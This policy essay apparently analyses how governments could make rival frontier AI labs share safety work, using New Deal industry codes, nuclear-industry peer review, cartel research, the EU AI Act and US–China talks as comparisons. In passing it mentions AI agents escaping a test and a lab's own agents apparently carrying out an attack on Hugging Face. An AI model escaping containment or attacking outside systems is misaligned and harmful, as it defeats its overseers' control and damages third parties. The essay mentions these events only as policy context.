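Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933, when many politicians blamed the Depression on "cut-throat" competition. The act suspended the antitrust laws and required each industry to agree on a "code of fair competition" (Taylor 2019, *Deconstructing the Monolith*). Companies could limit competition among themselves as long as they raised wages, which officials hoped would increase demand.

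Industries drafted the codes themselves, and a code became law once the president signed it. More than 700 applications arrived in the first six weeks, so officials couldn't review every provision, according to *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008). More than 400 codes required companies to file their prices openly and announce changes in advance. Steelmakers promised not to start building new furnaces. The ice industry's code barred companies from luring away each other's employees.

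A company that broke its code risked a fine of up to $500 a day, and its owner risked six months in prison. But the National Recovery Administration, the agency in charge, relied mainly on a badge called the Blue Eagle. Companies that complied could display it, and the government asked consumers to shop only where they saw it. When Henry Ford refused to sign the car industry's code, Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Maine announced that they would stop buying his cars.

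Taylor and Klein explain the system's collapse with a condition much like the one for a fine in the sharing game. A company complies if

θ₁B + θ₂F ≥ D + γ

B is the business a company would lose without the Blue Eagle, and F is the cost of the fine and prison. θ₁ and θ₂ are the probabilities the company attaches to these penalties. D is the extra profit from cheating, and γ is the cost of complying, mainly higher wages. Suppose cheating is worth $300 to a company and the two penalties together would cost it $1,000. If it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of suffering both, it expects to lose $500 in penalties by cheating, so it complies. If it learns that the chance is only 10 percent, it expects to lose $100 and cheats, although the law hasn't changed.

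Companies quickly learned that complaints rarely led to court. The agency's local offices handled 155,102 complaints before the act ended, but only 564 cases, or one in 275, reached the courts. In December 1933 the entire compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned because officials in Washington had done nothing about the cases the board had sent them. The board estimated that 30 percent of local companies were complying, though almost all local companies displayed the Blue Eagle.

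Companies also stopped valuing the badge. In a weekly sample of 200 newspaper advertisements, Taylor and Klein found that the share displaying it fell from a peak of 44 percent in autumn 1933 to about 22 percent in January 1934 and 5 percent a year later. In early 1934 the agency targeted a few prominent companies to make enforcement look more common than it was. Cheating spread anyway, and complaints about violations peaked in April and May. Taylor and Klein acknowledge that the badge's loss of value may have been partly a result of the codes failing, not just a cause.

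Some industries held together better than others. Taylor and Klein cite research by Matthew Krepps, who found that industries with open price filing, which was fairly easy to enforce, did better at raising their profit margins. Barbara Alexander found that industries did worse when their members' costs differed widely, because low-cost companies went back to competing on price once they saw nobody would stop them. *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Schuldt and Taylor, 2018) found that industries without an existing trade association were generally unable to collude at all. The codes' success did not benefit the public. *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal* (Taylor, 2002) found that the codes reduced manufacturing output.

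The Supreme Court struck down the act in May 1935, in *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, a case about Brooklyn poultry dealers who had broken their industry's code. The justices held unanimously that Congress had let the president approve codes without setting any real standard for them. They also held that Congress couldn't use its power over interstate commerce to regulate wages and hours in a local slaughterhouse.

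The ruling on interstate commerce would hardly help a frontier lab, which sells its models across the country. But Congress would be unwise to tell labs to write a safety code and leave the rest to the president, because courts could strike down the law for delegating too much power. They have rarely done so since 1935, but Congress could avoid the risk by specifying what the code has to achieve.

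### Nuclear plants inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), members agree on objectives that often go beyond federal rules, and teams that include engineers from other utilities visit every plant to see whether it meets them. In 2006 members lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments.

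After a visit, INPO gives the plant's owner a written report and a numerical rating, and later checks that the owner has fixed the problems. The reports are confidential, and members may not use what they learn for commercial advantage. But Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference where chief executives see the ratings ranked from best to worst.

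The industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can also read the reports. If a member won't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive approaches the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. INPO can eventually suspend the company, which would make insurance harder to get, but as of 2007 it had never had to do so.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, Rees considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation. The accident halted nuclear development in the United States, even for companies that had nothing to do with it. Operators therefore police one another out of self-interest, because an accident at any reactor could hurt them all.

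Government regulation also backs INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the plants, and it was considering stricter rules in the early 1980s while the industry was organising itself, according to the National Academies. INPO doesn't give the NRC its ratings of individual plants, but it encourages the plants to share them. If INPO finds a defect that a plant is legally required to report, it has to make sure someone reports it.

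Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to chief executives and tough private reviews, not federal authority. That explanation is hard to confirm because INPO has never operated without a regulator behind it. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US commission report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, concludes that offshore oil companies won't reduce risk enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone won't be enough.

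By INPO's own figures, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of its potential output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, while by 2007 the median plant produced over 91 percent and most had no such shutdowns. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement, since the NRC was regulating the same plants and operators were gaining experience.

Safety also saved utilities money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Many safety measures for AI models don't save their owners money this way. Utilities have also had less to fear from each other than AI labs do, since many sold electricity in separate territories. INPO says some now compete, and they don't share data on costs or power marketing.

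### How long do cartels last?

Price-fixing cartels provide more data on how agreements between rivals end. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Almost 80 percent ended when antitrust authorities intervened, and only six ended mainly because of cheating. The average may be too high, because very short-lived cartels often escape notice.

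A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales didn't match their quotas, and these cartels were less likely to collapse on their own. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that was well over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels that used a trade association were also less likely to collapse, though more likely to get caught.

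Cartels that punished cheats were more likely to collapse, but punishment may still have helped, since cartels with serious disagreements probably needed it more often. Collapse was also more likely if a member earned too little to cover its interest payments, because a company close to bankruptcy can't wait for future profits. An AI lab struggling to pay for its compute contracts might likewise abandon its safety commitments to start selling a model sooner.

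These results are an imperfect guide to a safety arrangement. Cartel members make money by overcharging customers, while much of the benefit of shared safety research goes to the public. Governments try to break up cartels, but they would be trying to hold a safety arrangement together. Cartel members can see from prices and sales when their agreement is failing, but labs could keep holding meetings and filing reports for years after they had stopped sharing anything useful. The survival of a safety arrangement would therefore be weak evidence that it was working. An agreement to slow AI development would be much more like a cartel, because a lab could win customers by secretly speeding up.

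### Few labs, but new ones keep arriving

Having only five or six frontier labs makes inspection cheaper, but it probably won't decide whether an enforced arrangement survives. In Taylor and Klein's model, agreements get harder to sustain as the number of companies grows, because each gets a smaller share of the joint profit. Levenstein and Suslow found no such effect among real cartels, which had between two and 35 members, but most were in highly concentrated industries, so the data may be weak evidence about crowded ones. INPO has also lasted with far more members than there are frontier labs, including 27 in 2007.

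New entrants are a bigger threat. Chinese producers increased their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel gave up the next year. AI labs also face foreign competitors, and new companies at home could threaten an arrangement too.

INPO now faces this problem. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework, because adapting it to smaller reactors raised questions and the NRC hadn't yet settled how it would oversee those reactors.

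A new AI developer could similarly argue that the established labs designed the tests to suit their own models. The government has an advantage over INPO here because it can make membership compulsory for any company that trains a sufficiently capable model.

Rapid change in AI makes all of this harder. INPO has spent decades refining its standards for large, conventional reactors, and its longer-term staff on loan from utilities typically stay for 18 to 24 months. Someone who left an AI lab for that long would return with largely outdated knowledge of its models. An arrangement between labs would need shorter staff loans and frequently revised tests. But each revision would give members a chance to weaken the rules, so the law should fix the duty to test and let members decide only the details.

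### Would one lab's accident hurt the others?

An accident at one AI lab does not yet hurt its rivals as much as an accident at one nuclear plant hurts other operators. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but California sued only OpenAI. If a lab has a bad accident, its customers can switch to a competitor's model, so the competitor might benefit. A catastrophe could change this by turning the public against the whole industry, but a safety arrangement that needs a catastrophe to motivate its members would start too late to prevent it.

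A government could create a shared penalty through insurance. Suppose five labs had to insure one another and split any bill equally. If one lab's carelessness caused $10 billion of damage, each lab would pay $2 billion, so the other four would have a strong reason to monitor it. But the careless lab's own bill would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, giving it less reason to be careful.

The insurer could reduce this problem by charging riskier labs more. Camacho reports that insurance companies use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. An insurer of AI labs would have a much shorter accident record and might get the prices badly wrong. Five labs also couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so insurance would work best for smaller accidents that reveal bad practice before something worse happens.

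### Checks, penalties and elections

Experience with open price filing supports building an arrangement around duties that inspectors can easily check. But easy measurements can also direct attention to the wrong thing. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that BP claimed to have reduced injuries and spills by about 75 percent since 1999. Investigators of its 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people, found that managers had concentrated on workers' personal safety and neglected the hazards that cause major accidents. An AI lab could similarly reduce its public model's harmful answers while paying little attention to what its agents do in-house.

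An AI regulator would supervise only a few labs, whereas the New Deal agency had hundreds of industries, so it could investigate every serious complaint. It would need to act on the first clear violation. David Mason, who ran the lumber industry's code, said that most companies complied for months because they feared punishment, until a few cheated openly and encouraged their neighbours to do the same.

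Penalties also have to be mild enough for officials to use. A government that relies on a lab's best model may be reluctant to ban that model over a late safety report. For smaller problems, a regulator could escalate gradually, as INPO does. It could start with a poor private rating, then write to the lab's board, then impose a fine, and ban new releases only if the lab kept refusing to comply. Borrowing from the cartels that compensated their members, it could also let a lab with few useful findings contribute compute or money instead.

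Elections can weaken even a credible penalty. The New Deal codes depended heavily on one administration, and judges split along party lines over whether the codes were constitutional. In district court cases on that question, 71 percent of Republican judges ruled against the government and 80 percent of Democratic judges ruled for it. Government lawyers tried to bring cases before friendly judges, which made enforcement look less dependable.

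INPO has outlasted many administrations because its members pay for it and insurers use its work. But Camacho reports that the NRC is cutting its oversight resources at the White House's direction, and that its chair has justified fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If utilities cooperate partly to avoid stricter regulation, a weaker NRC could eventually weaken INPO too.

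Federal AI policy changed sharply when Trump rescinded Biden's reporting requirements, so a voluntary accord with one president is a poor foundation for a lasting arrangement. A statute would be harder to reverse, particularly if insurers and large customers also wrote its safety ratings into their contracts.

### The leader's problem

The low-cost companies in Alexander's research had the most to gain from competing, so they had the most reason to abandon their codes. A leading AI lab would be in a similar position. If Lab A has ten good safety tests and Lab B has two, and both must share all of them, Lab A gives away ten and gets two.

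In the version of the sharing game with a clear leader, B's findings were worth only 1 to A, while disclosing its own cost A 3. A's findings are still worth 5 to B. Suppose B loses only 1 by disclosing, because A has little to learn from it. The table compares equal sharing with three possible repairs, using invented numbers:

| Arrangement | Lab A, the leader | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal sharing** | 1 − 3 = −2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
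| **B pays A 3** | 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 | 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 |
| **A shares six months late** | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| **A neutral custodian runs both labs' tests** | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |

Payment works if B pays A the value of the lost lead, which is $300 million at $100 million per unit. A price based on cost, as in the earlier data-sharing law example, would be far too low. If the tests cost $20 million to develop and B paid half, A would get $10 million toward a net loss of $200 million. The labs would surely disagree about how much the lead was worth, and a smaller competitor might not be able to pay anyway. The government could pay instead, but taxpayers might object to giving hundreds of millions of dollars to the richest lab.

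Delayed sharing lets A use its findings before B gets them. In the example, a six-month delay reduces A's loss from 3 to 1 and B's benefit from 5 to 4, so A breaks even. A delay could suit training methods that make models both safer and more useful. It would be a bad rule for warnings about a new danger, which B needs immediately, and for tests that would be obsolete before B received them.

If a neutral custodian ran A's tests on B's models, B would learn less than if it had the tests itself, but A would lose much less. A would also have less reason to cheat, because withholding would save it only 0.5. If officials caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500 million, compared with $3 billion under equal sharing. This looks like the best of the three repairs for tests. It wouldn't work for training methods, because B can't use a method without learning it.

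Equal sharing could also lead A to cut corners to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues note that a company has less incentive to trade safety for speed when it is far ahead, and sharing could narrow A's lead. A custodian reduces this danger because B doesn't get A's methods.

The leader's problem is easier to solve before anyone knows who the leader will be. With the numbers in the table, a lab would gain 4 from equal sharing as a follower and lose 2 as the leader, so it would accept if it thought its chance of becoming the leader was below two-thirds. Governments would therefore do better to bind labs while the race is close. They would also have to make leaving difficult, because the lab that pulled ahead would soon regret agreeing. Sematech let dissatisfied members leave, and some did.

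### Keeping outsiders out

Members can also use an arrangement to protect themselves from competition. In 1934 a review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that the New Deal agency had supported monopolies at the expense of small businesses. Levenstein and Suslow found that 36 percent of the cartels they studied had tried to exclude or weaken outsiders, for example by refusing to license technology. Makers of organic peroxides agreed which of them would buy which competitor. Cartels that used such tactics seemed somewhat less likely to break up, so an arrangement may last partly because it harms other companies.

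Lawmakers have raised this concern about the antitrust waiver that Amodei wants for AI labs, according to PYMNTS. An expensive compulsory test could keep newcomers out just as an explicit ban would. A $20 million test would use 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but two-thirds of a $30 million budget. INPO bases its dues on how many plants and reactors a member has, and an AI body could similarly charge developers according to the compute they use. It could also offer its tests to small companies for free.

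Members may also capture the regulator. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), a highly critical watchdog report, quotes an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". An AI regulator that relied on the labs' experts would be especially vulnerable to capture.

INPO has some safeguards. It doesn't campaign for nuclear power, and it has an advisory council of nine to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry. NRC employees can observe some of its work, but only if members agree. In 2007, all its board members were executives from member utilities.

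An AI body would need stronger protection because its members compete more directly. Congress could give outsiders a majority on the board, let every developer join on the same terms, and allow a company to appeal if the body refused to admit it or failed its model. Officials could attend all meetings, as they must under a section 708 agreement.

Labs will be more candid with inspectors if competitors and plaintiffs can't read the inspection reports, but if the body overseeing the arrangement keeps everything secret, the public can't tell whether it is protecting its members. The body could keep inspection reports private and publish its standards, its membership decisions and the reasons for both.

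## Can a mandate work when some labs are outside the state's reach?

A US law could make an American start-up join a safety arrangement, but not the Chinese labs Moonshot or DeepSeek. Those labs could use any leaked findings and contribute nothing. In the sharing game, mutual sharing was worth 2 to each lab. If leaks to foreign competitors reduce that value by 1, the fine has to exceed $4 billion instead of $3 billion at a detection rate of one in ten. If leaks reduce it by more than 2, the American labs would be better off if nobody shared.

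Some leaks do no harm. If a Chinese lab copies a test for hacking ability and finds that its own model is dangerous, Americans are safer too. Leaks of training methods would be the harmful ones.

Most Chinese labs also publish the weights of their best models, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes, so American companies can study and adapt them. The coding company Cursor built a model on top of one. But a lab that publishes weights can still keep its methods secret. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the full recipe for the training data.

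### How far behind are Chinese models?

By the most recent estimate, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes a comparison by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368, and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

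The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open model appears. Estimates made on release day therefore understate the usual lag.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months between January and May 2026. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai was 6–7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The US testing office CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind and thought the gap was widening, while an independent index showed it holding fairly steady (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race*). Britain's AI Security Institute saw the gap narrowing, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).

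Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Labs release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American model's score exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores, because comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it makes the lag look too short or too long. Raschka uses the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, which tends to make the lag look short. Epoch AI's data show how much the method matters. The average gap was 8 points and the frontier advances 14 points a year, so the lag at that rate is nearly seven months, not four.

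A range of three to seven months seems reasonable, with eight possible. This range covers only models that the public can use, and labs in either country may have better ones that they haven't released.

### How much delay does the lead allow?

Amodei argues that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, because unrestrained Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This gives a simple upper bound. If American labs make a fraction s less progress each month and Chinese labs keep their usual speed, a lead of L months lasts L/s months:

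| Lead today | Complete stop | 25% slower | 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 3 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| **7 months** | 7 months | 28 months | 70 months |
| **8 months** | 8 months | 32 months | 80 months |

A long pause would use up the lead, but most of the sharing duties considered so far would delay labs much less. A 5 percent levy on compute would set each lab back once, by about 16 days, or around a sixth of a three-month lead. Handing a finished test to a custodian would hardly delay a lab at all.

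The table may also be too pessimistic, because Chinese labs probably wouldn't keep their usual speed. Many people believe they rely on distilling American models, though several of the labs deny it. Nobody knows how much of their progress depends on having newer American models to learn from. If half of it does, a 25 percent slowdown at American labs would slow Chinese labs by 12.5 percent, and a three-month lead would last 24 months instead of 12. Chinese labs also lack chips, and a short American slowdown wouldn't supply them. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

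Even so, American politicians may never consider the US lead over China large enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Many wanted stricter controls on China first. Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

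Congress could try to settle this by suspending a mandate whenever the lead fell below, say, three months. But current estimates of the lead range from three to eight months, so the labs would fight over who measured it.

The United States also has some influence over foreign labs through chips. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. In principle, Washington could allow chip sales only to labs that agreed to report incidents. But companies that aren't buying have little reason to accept conditions, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy.

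### The EU's AI Act

The European Union can reach foreign labs because its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. These are the main duties for such models:

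| What the provider must do | Who gets the information |
|---|---|
| **Document how it trained and tested the model** | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, if they ask |
| **Explain the model's abilities and limits** | Companies that build products on it |
| **Test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce systemic risks** | The AI Office, if it asks |
| **Report serious incidents without undue delay** | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
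| **Give access for an official evaluation** | The Commission, or independent experts it appoints |
| **Summarise the training data** | The public |

A competitor gets almost nothing from the act except the public summary. The information for companies that build on the model is meant to help them use it rather than copy it. Officials must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only what they need. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, lets a newcomer ask for a competitor's study, but the act has no equivalent rule.

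The confidentiality rules still allow officials to issue warnings. If one lab reported that its agents had escaped from a test, the AI Office could presumably alert other labs without revealing how the lab trained the agents. An amendment requiring such alerts would create something close to a duty for rival labs to warn each other, and the EU already has the reporting system this would require.

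A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. None of the large Chinese developers was among the first signatories, though the act itself binds them if they offer models in the EU.

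Chinese labs may escape the EU's strictest duties because they train with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just over half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Its rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. The European Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

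### When European law lets rivals cooperate, and when it makes them

EU competition law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts many joint research projects. If the members are competitors, the automatic exemption applies only while their combined market share is 25 percent or less. All of them must have access to the results, and they can't agree to limit output or stop each other from doing similar research afterwards.

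A project that included every frontier lab would almost certainly exceed 25 percent. It could still be legal, but the labs would have to show that it improved technology, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricted competition no more than necessary, and left enough competition in place. Joint safety tests could probably meet these conditions, but an agreed slowdown would be much harder to justify.

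In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The case resembles the American smog case. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. But the Commission did accept the carmakers' joint work on quality standards for the cleaning fluid. AI labs could therefore standardise a test but couldn't agree to do only the minimum.

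European law can also force a dominant company to help its competitors. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the information that rival server software needed to work with Windows. Microsoft argued that this information included valuable trade secrets, but lost in court in 2007. According to the Commission, Microsoft charged unreasonable prices for the information until that October, more than three years after the order. Frontier labs' leads last only months, so a similar case would probably end long after the disputed model was obsolete.

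The legal test is demanding too. A competitor normally has to show that it can't do without what the dominant company is withholding, and that the refusal would eliminate effective competition. In a 2025 case about Google's software for cars, the EU's top court relaxed this test for platforms designed for other companies to use. That ruling might cover a lab that sells access to its model if the lab were dominant, but no frontier lab clearly is. Even a dominant lab could refuse access that would endanger security. A competitor seeking another lab's safety test would usually fail the ordinary legal test, because it can design its own.

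The Digital Markets Act comes closer to a direct duty to share. It requires Google to give competing search engines data on what people search for and click on, at a fair price and without identifying users. The EU has therefore accepted that a law can make one technology company supply data to another, although lawmakers wrote this one to increase competition, not safety.

### China's labs are rivals too

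China's strong AI models come from many separate organisations rather than one national project. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford study that lists more than a dozen Chinese organisations publishing strong models. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and three days later Alibaba previewed a model it claimed was second only to Anthropic's Fable, according to Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

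The Chinese government supports joint laboratories, but companies have used them to build competing models. In 2021, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, worked with Huawei on a language model called PanGu-α and with Baidu on another called ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The state supplied computing power and researchers to both projects without merging them.

China's policy on computing power is similar. Since 2022 the government has been building a national computing network with eight regional hubs, partly to move work from crowded eastern cities to places with cheaper electricity. Its 2023 rules on generative AI promote the shared use of computing resources, but no known published rule requires Alibaba to lend its chips to DeepSeek.

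Companies also had commercial reasons to publish their models. Baidu's chief executive had defended closed models until successful open competitors pushed the company to release open models of its own in June 2025. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, called for more support for open-source AI and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing. This policy encourages what companies were already doing, so they may stop publishing their models if the market changes.

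Beijing has much more power over what labs must give the state. The 2023 rules require providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms, and require officials to keep commercial secrets confidential. As in the EU, the information goes to the authorities, not to competitors.

In September 2021 China's industry ministry ordered rival internet companies to stop blocking links to one another's services, and they opened up slowly. Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, did so in stages, and Alibaba's shopping site Taobao took about three years to accept WeChat's payment service. Qian notes that WeChat is still closed to outside software that collects web data, and that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data. An order to share unpublished safety research would probably work even less well, because compliance would be harder to check than it is with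 links.

### What CERN had that AI lacks

Proposals for an international AI laboratory often take CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 because a large accelerator was too expensive for most of them to build alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. CERN's founding treaty excludes military work and requires that its results "be published or otherwise made generally available".

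CERN's rules were easy to accept because no company was selling particle discoveries. In AI, private companies already own the largest computers, armed forces want the results, and publishing some of those results would be dangerous. A laboratory limited to safety research would be closer to CERN, but it would still need models to study.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a safety laboratory of this kind, with its own computing power and engineers. The laboratory would get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that develop them, so a company could refuse. The paper also raises the concern that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from those companies, where their work may be more useful.

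*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further, proposing that one international body develop the most advanced AI and that member states prohibit anyone else from doing so. The ban would bind companies by taking away their main business. It seems unlikely that the United States would agree to this while it leads, or that China would while it hopes to catch up.

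Barnett and Scher want states to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, partly by controlling specialised chips. They admit it would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy. But states might find a halt easier to enforce than joint research, because labs wouldn't have to reveal anything to each other.

A treaty can reach companies if each member state passes a law to carry it out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, private companies must let international inspectors into their chemical plants, and the treaty protects confidential business information. An AI treaty could require states to admit inspectors to their frontier labs. The labs would still owe access only to inspectors, not to one another, unless the treaty also provided for warnings.

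### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are still a long way from a treaty. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a separate channel for AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). But the White House gave no date for opening the channel, and it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

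On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could eventually help labs in both countries, though the exchange would be between governments.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This promise covers only government conduct and places no obligations on the labs. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

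The incident channel could affect companies more than the military promise does. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. The American duty to report AI incidents has no stated penalty. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

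The US government also can't warn the Chinese government about something the lab hasn't noticed. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to find that its own agents were probably behind it. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US might have sent no warning through the channel during those nine days.
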